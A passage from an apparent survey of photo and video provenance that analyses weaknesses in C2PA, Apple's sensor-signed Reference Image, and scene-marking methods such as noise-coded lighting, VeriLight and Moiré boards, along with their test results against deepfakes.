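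Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. UMBC's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which announces a talk about the work, says the team's formal analysis nevertheless found that cameras and validators strongly agree on the assertions in a manifest and that tampering with those assertions is evident. C2PA seems to fail the first goal because validators may not check whether a key has been revoked. Someone with a stolen key can sign whatever they like, and a validator that skips this check will accept it even after the owner has reported the theft.

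### Revoked certificates and replaceable dates

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits requires the validator to ask the certificate authority about a specific certificate, which tells the authority that somebody is looking at a picture signed with that certificate. Every photograph taken on a Pixel 10 has its own certificate, so the request could identify the exact picture.

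A revoked certificate may therefore continue to work. More than six months after Nikon's revocation, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature on the pug image as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, marked it invalid, but neither tool indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Golaszewski and colleagues want to make the check compulsory and use a more private method. A validator could download a complete list of revoked certificates and search it locally, so that the authority would never learn which picture prompted the search. The specification expressly forbids such lists. The team's argument seems right, because C2PA's current rule weakens security to protect privacy when a list could serve both. (The list might get long if one faulty phone had signed thousands of pictures, but that is a much smaller problem.)

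In the formulas above, the timestamp t covers the signature s, but the claim C contains no reference to t, so somebody can remove the timestamp and attach another without breaking the signature. The team altered the date on a picture this way, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify website displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement timestamp should normally make a picture look newer than it is. That could let someone pass off an old photograph of a riot as this week's. Two copies of a genuine picture with different dates could also give someone an excuse to dismiss it. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting timestamped evidence inside the signed assertions, where nobody could replace it without invalidating the signature.

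### Unprotected bytes and inconsistent validators

C2PA lets a camera exclude parts of a file from the hash, partly so photographers can remove private information, such as their location, before they publish a picture. But if the hash doesn't cover the location, someone can also change it.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location in this way. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location recorded in a photograph from the phone, and a validator called Proofmode Verify showed the false location without detecting the change. The picture itself was still protected against such changes, but for a photograph of a disputed military strike, the location may matter most.

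The team recommends protecting the whole file and recording legitimate deletions with additional signatures. The Pixel has already improved somewhat. According to UMBC, its first version also left EXIF data (the standard metadata that a camera writes into a photograph) out of the signed claim.

In the team's tests, validators could disagree about whether to accept a picture, and even about whether AI had generated it. One cause is that version 2.2 manifests don't record which version of the rules they follow. The specification is also unclear about how to identify the current manifest in a file that has several, and validators may ignore fields with errors in them. A news editor who gets conflicting results has no obvious way to choose between them, and a forger can cite the favourable one. The proposed fix is to require validators to give consistent results.

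Certification should catch problems like these, but Golaszewski and colleagues say that the conformance programme sets no security requirements for validators. It relies mostly on companies' own statements and does not examine their source code or test their products. They recommend independent security audits.

UMBC's researchers found that the Pixel complied with the specification even when its claims lacked important metadata. Its top rating is decent evidence of strong key protection, but a viewer can learn little from it about how much of the file the key protects.

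### Records that expire

Arizona's Secretary of State ran a pilot with signed pictures. One picture passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This problem, which is partly due to expired certificates, makes C2PA unsuitable for many official archives. Golaszewski and colleagues note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, while some financial records must last for 25.

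A trusted timestamp usually solves this by showing that the camera signed before the certificate expired. The Pixel has an offline clock for this reason. But timestamps are optional in C2PA, and a replacement timestamp may be dated after the certificate expired. A lasting record therefore needs both a mandatory timestamp and the fix that stops people from replacing it.

### C2PA's response

C2PA does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to the analysis. It has responded mainly by including some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, which C2PA (2026) dates to 5 January. That was more than three months before the study appeared, so the coalition had presumably heard about the findings privately. The Pixel 10 Pro also includes some of the team's suggestions.

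Version 2.4 followed in April 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues say that it addressed none of their remaining concerns and that the weaknesses affect every version from 2.2 to 2.4. The coalition still seems to hold that privacy justifies making revocation checks optional.

The researchers advised against relying on the standard for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures until it improves, but C2PA's members have continued to release products. Canon started offering its system to news organisations the month after the researchers gave this advice. Canon could reasonably argue that a signed photograph, even with known weaknesses, is better evidence than an unsigned one if editors treat it as one clue among several. The researchers worry that editors and the public won't treat it that way, partly because some promotional material has overstated what a manifest proves.

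Google makes more modest claims. Before the study came out, Lynch and Hanna wrote that Content Credentials aren't the only solution and that Google was working with C2PA on assurance levels with deeper hardware protection. Higher levels might reduce key theft, but validators would still need to check whether a stolen key had been revoked.

### Which faults can engineers fix?

Most of the faults described in the UMBC analysis can be fixed. Validators can check for revocation by default, the specification can bind the timestamp to the claim, and cameras can protect more of the file. Ordinary software bugs can be fixed too. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* (2026) listed a fault in how Adobe's C2PA library validated certificates. It affected versions before 0.90.6, so developers could fix it by updating the library.

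Fixing the Z6III should also be possible, but modern cameras have many features that combine, import or edit pictures, and each may offer a way to get outside data signed. Manufacturers can test for such gaps but can't be sure they have found them all. Apple's design for signing at the image sensor would leave less software between capturing an image and signing it.

Even with perfect software, a valid signature cannot rule out a staged or recaptured scene, a misleading statement by a legitimate signer, or an unnoticed key theft. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* also describes forgers who remove a manifest and sign a new one with different assertions, so viewers need to check who signed. Screenshots and many uploads strip the signed record, so its absence is not evidence that a picture is fake.

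As with device attestation, better generators don't help anyone forge the signature. But they can make a staged or recaptured scene more convincing, and they make it harder for a viewer to spot the problem by eye when a bad signature is accepted.

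## Signing an image at the camera sensor

Some new iPhones can sign a photograph inside the image sensor, before the phone's software handles it. This removes the weakness behind the Nikon episode, in which a camera put a valid signature on whatever its software submitted.

### Between the light and the signature

Software has to process a sensor's output before anyone can view it as a picture. In most colour cameras, each light-sensitive point sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records one brightness value. A sensor with 12 million points delivers 12 million numbers, but a full-colour picture of that size needs 36 million. Software estimates the missing two thirds from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. It also brightens the corners, where most lenses deliver less light, and adjusts the range of brightness to suit a screen (tone mapping).

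Camera makers can sign either the sensor's raw values or the finished picture. A signature on the raw values covers what came through the lens, but any software that makes the data viewable breaks it. A finished picture can be viewed with its signature intact, but that signature covers whatever data reached the last step. In a design post of 15 September, Apple (2026) points out that false data can enter on the link between the sensor and the processor, or a compromised operating system can alter the picture before the camera signs it.

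*Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) explains that the standard connection between the sensor and the processor in phones and cameras carries pixels with no encryption and no proof of where they came from. The processor therefore treats a false feed as its own camera's output. If an app then signs the result, the signature shows only that the app received those pixels.

### How a reference image is made

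With Apple Reference Image, which Apple introduced in September 2026, the phone makes a signed "digital negative" that Apple's servers later turn into a picture.

1. **Choice.** The photographer selects Reference mode in the camera app.
2. **Restart.** The sensor restarts in a special state that prevents its own firmware from changing the pixels.
3. **Sensor signature.** The sensor signs the raw pixels and its own metadata immediately after capture.
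4. **Phone signature.** The Secure Enclave, the phone's protected processor, signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as focal length and digital zoom. These details can't alter the pixels.
5. **Development.** If the photographer asks for a reference image, the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see the data. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone, and produce a JPEG.
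6. **Final signature.** Apple's signing service signs the JPEG.

In Apple's Reference Image feature, each sensor generates its own private key on the factory line and never releases it, according to *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026). Apple certifies only the matching public key. Sam Gregory has worked on verifiable photography for about fifteen years with the organisation WITNESS and contributed to C2PA's guiding principles. Apple briefed him before the launch.

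The photographer gets an ordinary photo, which they can edit as they like, and a reference image, which still contains anything they removed from the photo. A viewer can switch between the two to see what changed, so software doesn't have to decide whether an edit was honest. After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner restores it.

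Apple says it sends the negative to a server, even though the phone can process its own pictures, because an attacker who controls the phone's operating system could interfere with processing on the phone but could not reach the servers. Apple also says, in passages of its post reproduced in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), that outside experts can examine the software that develops the negative. A manufacturer's processing inside an ordinary camera is usually much harder to inspect.

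The final signature combines two methods, one of them designed to withstand quantum computers. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that Apple wants these images to stay verifiable for a long time, which would suit the archives that had trouble with expiring C2PA records.

### Two bounds on the time

A single timestamp shows only that a photograph was taken before a certain time, so Reference Image uses two. Phones in regular contact with Apple's timestamp service fetch a signed token every 15 minutes on average and keep the latest one. After taking a picture, a phone requests another token.

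| Time | Event | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The phone fetches token A | |
| 14:09 | The photographer takes a picture, and the phone binds token A to it | Not taken before 14:02 |
| 14:10 | The phone obtains token B for the picture | Not taken after 14:10 |

The range is therefore

14:02 ≤ capture ≤ 14:10

Token A serves much the same purpose as the challenge in a live check. Only the timestamp service can sign a token, so nobody could have had this one before 14:02, and a picture signed together with it must be newer. Token B has to cover the signed picture, so the picture must already exist when the service issues the token.

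The lower bound stops someone from passing off a photo of last year's riot as this week's, because an old capture can't contain a recent lower bound. The upper bound stops someone from pretending that they photographed a damaged car before an accident, because the service won't backdate an upper bound. In C2PA, by contrast, somebody can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature.

The width of the range depends on the connection. If tokens arrived exactly every 15 minutes, the latest token would be 7.5 minutes old, on average, when someone took a picture. Uneven gaps raise that average, because a picture is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If half the gaps lasted 5 minutes and half lasted 25, the average gap would still be 15 minutes, but the latest token would be almost 11 minutes old on average.

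Without a connection, the range can become wide. TechSpot reports that the phone can add the upper bound later. Suppose a photographer loses the signal at 09:00, takes a picture at 13:30 and gets the signal back at 20:00. The proof then shows only that the picture was taken within those 11 hours, which may be enough to establish which day a building collapsed but not whether it collapsed before or after a particular air strike.

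Apple says that earlier systems, which took the time from the phone's general operating system, fall short of its bounds. That isn't a fair description of the Pixel 10, which has a protected clock and trusted timestamps. The lower bound is still an improvement on a timestamp alone.

### Who can link the pictures?

Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, whichever phone took it, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer or reveal that two pictures came from the same phone. According to a passage quoted in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026), Apple had people in conflict zones in mind.

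Bruce Schneier, a security writer, writes that the system can also verify that several images came from the same iPhone. This appears to be a mistake. As one of his readers pointed out, Apple promises in its post that an outside observer can't tell whether any two reference images came from the same device.

That promise covers only outsiders. Apple keeps a private record of which sensor produced each numbered photo, because it needs one to withdraw pictures from a faulty or compromised sensor. It says that the service holding the record never receives the images and that the public cannot access the record. The photographer is anonymous to a hostile government looking at the published picture, but has to trust Apple to protect the record.

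The negative is much less private than the finished image. Another of Schneier's readers quoted a warning on Apple's support page that a photo shared before development may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer had zoomed in. Someone who sends a picture to a newspaper in a hurry could therefore reveal more than they would with an ordinary camera mode.

Apple also contrasts its approach with systems that require a photographer or institution to vouch for the image with their own credentials. Some professional cameras work this way, but the Pixel 10, like Apple's approach, keeps the photograph separate from the photographer's identity. The two phones differ more in where they sign the image and who can check the processing.

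### Fraud scores and revocation

Apple uses a machine-learning model to score whether the raw data has the physical characteristics that Apple expects from its sensors. This check is less certain than the signature checks, which give a definite yes or no. Gregory explains that Apple also tracks the pictures from each sensor over time and can revoke all of a sensor's pictures if they drift too far from what the hardware should produce.

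This is a form of artifact detection, but it is easier than checking pictures from the internet because Apple knows exactly which sensors it is checking and sees their data before compression. A new image generator doesn't change how those sensors behave, although a forger might learn to imitate that behavior.

Apple keeps the workings of the model secret so that attackers can't design around it. Gregory finds this defensible, since fraud teams commonly do the same. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the model flags a genuine picture. If a million people used the mode and the model wrongly flagged one sensor in 10,000, a hundred honest photographers would lose the proof attached to all their pictures.

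MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) describes privacy text in a test version of iOS that lets Apple refuse to authenticate pictures from a sensor that might be compromised. The text also lets Apple withdraw earlier authentications, for one photo or for everything from one sensor. This is far more precise than Nikon's response, which affected honest users as well as the fakes.

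Apple's phones check for revocation against a list stored on the device, so the check doesn't reveal to any server which picture prompted it. Golaszewski and colleagues wanted the same for C2PA, and Apple's system is decent evidence that a large company considers the idea practical. A phone that has been offline for a week could still miss a recent revocation.

One of Schneier's readers suggested that if Apple revokes everything from a compromised phone, an opponent could compromise a journalist's phone to discredit the journalist's evidence. Revoking single photos helps only if Apple can tell which ones are genuine, and it may have to decide this without seeing the photos.

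### Processing inside the phone

*Signing Right Away* shares Apple's starting point but keeps everything on the device. Jang's design protects the path from the sensor to the processor in four ways:

- **Authentication.** The sensor and processor prove their identities to each other before any pictures pass between them.
- **Confidentiality.** The sensor encrypts the image data.
- **Integrity.** The sensor adds a short code, calculated from the data and a secret key, to every packet or frame. If anyone changes the data on the way, the processor's own calculation no longer matches.
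- **Replay protection.** Each frame has a number or a one-time value, so the processor can reject an old frame that someone sends again.

The data then enters a protected area of the processor that the phone's main operating system can't read. Software there checks and decrypts the data, turns it into a JPEG, writes a C2PA manifest and signs it. The picture is therefore already signed when it reaches the part of the phone where ordinary apps run.

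Jang supports his concern about keys by citing the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted private signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras and so undermined the image authentication systems that relied on them. In his design, the private key never leaves the protected area. Apple keeps its capture keys inside the sensors for a similar reason.

| | Apple Reference Image | Signing Right Away |
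|---|---|---|
| Protection at the sensor | Sensor signs the raw pixels | Sensor encrypts and authenticates the data |
| Processing | Apple's cloud | Protected area of the device |
| Final signature | Apple's, shared by all phones | The device's own |
| Output | Apple's format | C2PA |
| Status | On sale in two phone models | Published design, informed by prototyping |

In both designs, the public sees only the final signature and can't check the sensor's part. They have to rely on Apple's servers in one design and on the protected area of somebody's phone in the other. Apple's servers seem safer against an attacker who owns the phone. Jang's approach doesn't need an upload, works with existing C2PA software and could cover video, but it would inherit C2PA's weaknesses, such as validators that skip the revocation check.

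The designs also serve different people. Jang presents the device's unique signature as proof of authorship, which would help a photographer in a copyright dispute. Apple's design hides the device's identity, which would help a whistleblower. Another reader of Schneier's blog described these as competing uses, and it's hard to see how one default setting could suit both.

Jang rates his design's resistance to tampering as very high, but this is his own assessment, not the result of an attack trial. The parts are at least realistic, since an industry group, the MIPI Alliance, has standardised similar protection for the link between sensor and processor, mainly to make the cameras in self-driving cars trustworthy. That standard protects the data only as far as the processor. Jang's main addition is a signed file that people elsewhere can check.

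### Proving which edits followed

News organisations rarely publish a picture exactly as the camera took it. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that photo editors routinely crop pictures, adjust the exposure and add captions. These edits need not mislead anyone, but they change the file's digital fingerprint, so the camera's signature no longer matches.

C2PA handles edits by adding another signed record, which requires trust in the editing software. Apple lets viewers compare the edited picture with the reference image, but this may expose something the editor had good reason to remove. For example, a newspaper that blurs a protester's face can't publish the reference image without revealing the face.

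Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way round this. Such a proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Call the original photograph P, the camera's signature s, the permitted edit E and the published picture P′. The newspaper proves that it has some P and s for which

Verify(P, s) = valid, and P′ = E(P)

A reader's software receives P′, the proof, and a description of E, but never P. If E is "crop to this rectangle", the reader learns that the published picture is an unaltered part of a signed photograph, while everything outside the rectangle stays secret.

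The proof requires a lot of computation because it has to cover millions of pixels. A slow proof would be a problem when several agencies are racing to publish images of the same event.

Somebody also has to decide which edits to permit. Even if a proof shows that an editor only cropped a picture, the picture can still mislead if the crop removed a man holding a gun.

### When the subject is a screen

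Suppose someone displays a generated picture on a good monitor and photographs it in Reference mode. The sensor captures real light, the signatures are valid and the cloud develops the negative correctly. Everything Apple's system certifies about the picture is true, even though the event it shows never happened.

Apple's wording mostly allows for this. In its post, Apple promises only that an iPhone's sensor took the photograph within a certain period, and the launch announcement from Apple (2026) refers to confirming what the sensor saw. A photograph of a monitor meets both descriptions. But many people will take "authentic" to mean that the event took place, particularly since Apple's post opens with photographs meant to prove that something happened.

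Recapture also weakens the time bounds, because they date when light reached the sensor, not when the event in the picture happened. If somebody today photographs a screen showing last year's riot, the new picture correctly gets today's bounds.

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that people on Hacker News and Reddit raised this problem when they questioned what the system proves. They also questioned whether the system suits identity checks, where someone could photograph a picture of another person's face.

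Gregory says that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the analysis behind the fraud score looks for recaptured pictures, although specialist camera apps have done so for some time. The score as he describes it may not help much, because it tests whether the data looks like the output of an Apple sensor, and a photograph of a monitor would also look like that. Apple would need a separate check for traces of a screen, and that check might become less reliable as displays improve.

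Recording depth is the best-known countermeasure on sale against photographing a screen. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* explains that Sony's cameras record 3D depth information with the signature, as evidence that the photographer captured a physical space. All of a monitor is at nearly the same distance from the camera, while the kerb, cars and houses on a street are at different distances. Better image generators don't change this, because the screen is flat however realistic the picture on it looks.

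A flat result from the check can't prove that a picture is dishonest, because paintings, documents and posters are flat too. Depth is also hard to measure in distant scenes. Methods that compare two viewpoints rely on a shift that is inversely proportional to distance, so the difference in shift between objects at 1 and 2 metres is 50 times as large as the difference between objects at 50 and 100 metres. A mountain range may therefore look almost as flat as a photograph of one.

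Public evidence about how often Sony's check fails is scarce, and an APCER or BPCER of the kind that test laboratories publish for liveness products would help buyers a great deal. Depth also can't expose a staged scene, since actors and props are three-dimensional. (Marks placed in the scene itself, such as coded light, are another approach to showing where and when a camera recorded something.)

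Apple says the negative contains pixel data, sensor metadata and time bounds, but does not mention depth. Until Apple explains how it handles recapture, an editor should treat a reference image as strong evidence about the camera and weaker evidence about the event.

### One company, two phones

Apple makes the sensor's signing system, the phone and the cloud software. It also certifies the keys, runs the timestamp service, scores the pictures for fraud and decides which ones to revoke. One reader of Schneier's blog commented critically that the photographer no longer has to vouch for the image, and that Apple does so instead after the image is uploaded to its servers. This arrangement may well be more secure than one with many suppliers, since it has fewer gaps between suppliers, but an error or policy change at Apple would affect every picture.

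Other readers asked why Apple hadn't used C2PA, which would let the pictures work with tools from other companies. Apple argues in its post that C2PA records are added after capture and are vulnerable at any point in the editing chain. In Jang's design, however, a protected camera can also produce a C2PA file, so the problem isn't entirely the format's fault. Apple's common signature and private revocation lists would be harder to fit into the current standard.

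Apple lets other companies' apps show reference images on iOS, iPadOS and macOS 27, but many newsrooms, courts and insurers use Windows.

The mode also works only with the main camera on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, not their ultra-wide or telephoto cameras. It produces only still images, while many disputed recordings of violence or police conduct are videos. Apple may have plans for video, since the text that MacRumors found before launch mentioned "photos or videos". The photographer has to select the mode beforehand, so someone who grabs a phone to record an unexpected event will often end up with an ordinary picture.

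Gregory calls the approach the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. Judging by the design alone, that seems fair if "reality" means the light that reached the sensor. But no independent security test appears to have been published in the first months after launch, so the evidence for the system still comes largely from Apple's own account. The design of Nikon's feature also seemed sound, and a photographer found the flaw about a week after its release.

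## Marking a scene with coded light or optical patterns

Some researchers mark the scene instead of the file, because a camera that signs images at the sensor protects only its own pictures. At a public speech, hundreds of people may be filming on ordinary phones that the speaker can't choose. A lamp that flickers in a secret pattern, or a striped badge on the speaker's jacket, can leave a trace in every recording made there.

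*Improvements to time bracketed authentication* (2003) proposed lighting a scene partly with lamps whose brightness, colour or position followed the sound in the room. The picture would then show changes that matched the soundtrack, so anyone who replaced the words would have to fake the lighting too. Newer versions try to hide the lighting changes from people in the room.

### A lamp with a secret code

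In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, Michael and colleagues vary a lamp's brightness slightly, following a secret random code. This resembles the screen-light tests on callers' faces, except that the check happens only once a video is disputed, perhaps months later.

For one point in the scene, the camera records

y(t) = (l + c(t)) × r + n(t)

Here y(t) is the brightness in frame t, l is the lamp's average power and c(t) is the code, which averages zero. The number r describes how much of the lamp's light reaches the camera from that point, and n(t) is the camera's noise. Multiplied out, the recording is l × r + c(t) × r + n(t). To anyone without the code, the middle term looks like a little extra noise. Someone with the code can recover r:

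r ≈ Σ c(t) y(t) / Σ c(t)²

This works because the steady light and the noise have nothing to do with the code, so over many frames their contributions nearly cancel. The following invented example leaves out noise and compares a real wall (l = 100, r = 0.5) with a poster that a forger pasted in afterwards:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Recovered r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | |
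| Real wall | 50.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| Pasted poster | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The wall and the poster look equally bright, but only the wall's brightness changes with the lamp's. Real footage needs far more than six frames because camera noise can easily hide the code. Most of the experiments used 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames a second. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of frames, so making a recording four times as long only doubles the ratio.

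The code uses frequencies between 2 and 9 cycles a second. Slower changes might make a camera adjust its exposure, and video at 24 frames a second can't capture anything faster than 12 cycles a second. Within its range, the code is weakest at the frequencies where people notice flicker most.

### What the code reveals

Repeating the calculation for every pixel gives a "code image", which shows the scene as if the coded lamp were the only light. Pasted objects usually appear black, but so do dark or shadowed objects, so an analyst has to compare the code image with the original frame. Shadows help distinguish pasted objects from real ones. In a conference room, a ceiling light almost hid the shadow of a man's head cast by a lamp, but the shadow was obvious in the code image. A stuffed animal that the researchers had pasted onto the table cast no such shadow.

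The code also shows when the camera recorded each part of a video. Researchers staged a television interview in which the guest worried about fake campaign videos. They then edited in answers from his sound check so that he seemed to encourage such videos. By matching each clip to the code, they could tell, without the original recording, that the camera had recorded the answers before the questions.

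Michael and colleagues tried the method in nine real settings, including a lecture hall, a sunlit outdoor scene and a public event where none of the more than 100 people in the audience noticed the code. The timing analysis still worked after YouTube and Reddit had compressed the videos. Heavy compression, movement and light from uncoded lamps degraded the code images sooner than the timing analysis. Outdoors, sunlight hid the code in most of the picture, so the researchers had to use shaded patches to align the video.

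These trials show that the method can work, but they mostly measured signal strength and give little evidence of how often it would fail. A person has to interpret the images, so a newsroom would want to know how often a trained analyst misses a fake or doubts a genuine clip. Edits that change only how much light a surface reflects, such as a change of colour, are especially hard to detect. Other edits by someone who knew about the code tended to leave traces, though Michael and colleagues expect attackers to find better methods.

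A lamp can carry a code in its colour as well as its brightness. In *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras*, Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) switch between two mixtures of coloured LED light that look almost the same white to a person but differ slightly to a camera. A 10-second clip can hold 128 bits, enough for a place and a time. Their prototype is a light box, so the method is not yet ready for a whole room. Kawachi and colleagues also suggest that cameras could detect such a mark and refuse to record, which would be useful in a cinema but could also stop people from filming the police.

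### Describing the speaker in light

A random code has no connection with what the speaker says. Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)*, argue that someone could therefore copy a valid code from a real video onto a fake. Michael and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that the code carries an image of the original scene, so a copy tends to bring traces of that scene with it. VeriLight, the system that Schwartz and colleagues built, instead sends out a description of the speaker's face:

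1. **Watch.** A small unit near the speaker films the face in windows of 4.5 seconds.
2. **Describe.** Software measures whose face it is and how the lips and face move. It reduces each of these two measurements to 150 bits.
3. **Authenticate.** The unit uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the description. Nobody without the key can produce a matching code for a different description.
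4. **Project.** During the next window, a small projector shows the description and its code as a faintly flickering grid on a nearby wall, curtain or podium.
5. **Compare.** When someone later submits a video, a checking service reads the grid, verifies the code and measures the face in the video again. If the two descriptions differ too much, it reports a fake.

The second step can't use an ordinary cryptographic hash, because two honest cameras never record exactly the same face, and such a hash changes completely after the slightest difference. VeriLight uses a hash that changes gradually. If θ is the angle between two sets of measurements, treated as long arrows, the expected number of differing bits is

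d = 150 × θ / 180°

Two honest recordings 18° apart would differ in about 15 bits, while unrelated ones at 90° would differ in about 75.

The grid has 87 data cells, each carrying 12 bits per window, for a total of 1,044 bits, some of which are used for error correction. A typical public-key signature would take up too much of this space, so Schwartz and colleagues chose a secret key that the unit shares with the checking service. As a result, viewers can't check a video themselves and have to trust the service, which could also produce valid codes for false descriptions.

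### How VeriLight performed

Four cameras recorded twenty people reading speeches aloud near the unit, producing 474 videos. The researchers used five deepfake models to change either the speaker's identity or the movements of the face, and left the projected grid unchanged. VeriLight detected all of the more than 2,000 fakes, with an AUC of at least 0.99 for each model. Its mistakes were mostly false alarms on real videos where the face-tracking software made errors. In six real recordings, all from one person's session, it couldn't find the grid.

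This result should age better than an artifact detector's, because VeriLight doesn't look for a generator's mistakes. A perfect deepfake of different words still has different lip movements. But short edits are harder to catch. In a separate test of the facial-movement description, without the light, nine people read sentences and the researchers replaced individual words:

| Share of a 4.5-second window altered | AUC, VeriLight's description | AUC, best of ten artifact detectors |
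|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 40–50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 30–40% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 20–30% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 10–20% | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The last row covers edits of roughly half a second to a second, long enough to swap one word for another. Inserting an extra "not" would be riskier for the forger because it would shift everything after it and spoil the match in later windows.

A forger could also try to make a face that looks different to people but gives VeriLight's software the same measurements. Schwartz and colleagues retrained two deepfake models to do this. One learned to pass by reproducing the speaker's real expressions, which defeated the purpose, and the other never passed. Small alterations to finished videos worked in 4.5% of cases (apparently 1 of 22), and only when they were strong enough to make the picture flicker. The researchers left tests of similar alterations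 to lip movement for later work, so the defence against those is less certain.

VeriLight supports stationary cameras up to 3 metres from the speaker and 60 degrees to the side, although zoom extends the range. That covers an interview or the front row of a press conference, but not most of the crowd at a rally. The grid still worked after a 90% cut in the video's data rate. It also worked outdoors under cloud, but it needs surrounding light below about 4,000 lux, roughly 20 times a typical indoor level, so direct sunlight is too bright. People who knew where to look for the flicker mostly did little better than guessing when they tried to spot it, though plain dark surfaces made it easier to see.

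VeriLight also does not check clothing, background or sound, so a forger could dub new words over unchanged lips without changing its measurements. Schwartz and colleagues suggest adding a hash of a live transcript, which would bring back the link between light and sound proposed in 2003.

### Stripes that follow the camera

When one wire fence stands behind another, you often see broad dark bands that slide as you walk past, which is called the Moiré effect. *Moiré Video Authentication* (Qing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect in a flat board that needs no power and could be worn as a badge. The front layer is a plastic sheet of narrow parallel lenses, and the back layer is a sheet of printed lines spaced slightly differently from the lenses.

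The bands have to move in step with the board's position in the picture. The derivation is short:

1. Suppose the camera moves sideways by x at a distance D from the board. Because the layers are a small gap g apart, one appears to slide over the other by δ = g × x / D.
2. If p is the spacing of the printed lines, a slide of p moves the bands through one full cycle. Their phase therefore changes by φ = 2π × δ / p = 2π × g × x / (p × D).
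3. The same camera movement shifts the whole board in the picture by u = f × x / D, where f is the focal length of the lens.
4. Dividing the second result by the third gives φ = [2π × g / (p × f)] × u.

The equation no longer contains x or D. Everything in the square brackets stays constant during a recording unless someone zooms, so a graph of φ against u should be a straight line, and their correlation should be close to 1 in absolute value. The verifier doesn't need to know how far away the camera was or what lens it had.

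Turning the camera moves the board in the picture without moving the bands, so the software estimates the turn from four printed markers at the board's corners and subtracts it. The test doesn't work if neither the board nor the camera moves.

The prototype's layers have periods of 0.508 and 0.52 millimetres, a difference of only 0.012:

Distance between bands = 0.508 × 0.52 / 0.012 ≈ 22 mm

Magnification = 0.508 / 0.012 ≈ 42

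With a gap of 1 millimetre and a camera 2 metres away, a 10-centimetre step to the side slides the layers by 0.05 millimetres. The bands move about 42 times as far, or about 2 millimetres, which a camera is much more likely to record.

### Real, generated and rendered boards

Qing and colleagues filmed 12 people in 29 scenes with an iPhone 15. They used three video generators, Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine and LTX-2, to produce similar clips. Text prompts alone never gave a usable pattern, so the researchers supplied a real first frame. They generated about 320 videos and discarded roughly 70%, mostly because the board visibly warped, vanished or came away from the person's hands. For a third group of videos, they used Blender, a graphics program, to calculate how light would pass through a virtual board.

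| Videos | Number tested | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 87 | 0.87 |
| AI-generated, after screening | 92 | 0.57 |
| Rendered in Blender | 70 | 0.99 |

Real and generated videos differ widely on average, but the groups overlap, so the AUC is 0.845. Qing and colleagues describe real recordings as consistently near-perfect, which seems too generous for a mean of 0.87. Including the discarded videos would have made the test look better, since those were obviously fake.

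A mean of 0.57 is surprisingly high for bands that supposedly don't follow the physics. One likely reason is that the software calculates correlations over only 30 frames at a time. If the board drifts steadily left for a second and the bands drift steadily in either direction, the two will correlate well even when the speed is wrong.

The real and generated videos also weren't fully comparable. The real ones ran at about 60 frames a second and the generated ones at 24 or 25, many of them at lower resolution. The researchers tracked the generated boards partly by hand to give the fakes the best chance, but poor tracking could have lowered their scores. Converting the real videos to the same format and tracking them in the same way would show how much these differences matter.

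The rendered videos are the most important result for judging the method's future. Qing and colleagues made them to check their software under ideal conditions, and the check succeeded. But these videos scored higher than the real ones even though no physical board was filmed. The test therefore separates real video from the output of current learned generators, but not from everything a computer can produce. The researchers acknowledge that someone could combine a rendered board with a generated scene, but argue that matching the light, shadows and perspective would take immense manual effort. That is a reasonable description of the effort needed today, but nothing in the optics prevents it from becoming easier.

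Awkward angles also cause problems. In extra simulations, a board with two sets of stripes had mean correlations of 0.67 and 0.57 when it rotated in a complicated way, even though its physics was correct. The average for the AI-generated videos was also 0.57.

The board also does not protect the face above it. Qing and colleagues admit that a face swap passes the test if it leaves the stripes alone. They propose giving each person a unique pattern, or asking callers to wave the board in front of their face, which would make it a challenge much like passing a hand across the face. They have tested neither proposal. They also argue that a real board pasted into another video would fail because its bands would no longer match its movement. They considered this too obvious to test, but a security method still needs that experiment.

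### Secret codes and public patterns

| Method | What the forger must lack | Who can check a video |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-coded lamp | The code | Whoever holds the code |
| VeriLight | The key | The service that holds the key |
| Moiré board | The ability to calculate the bands | Anyone with the software |

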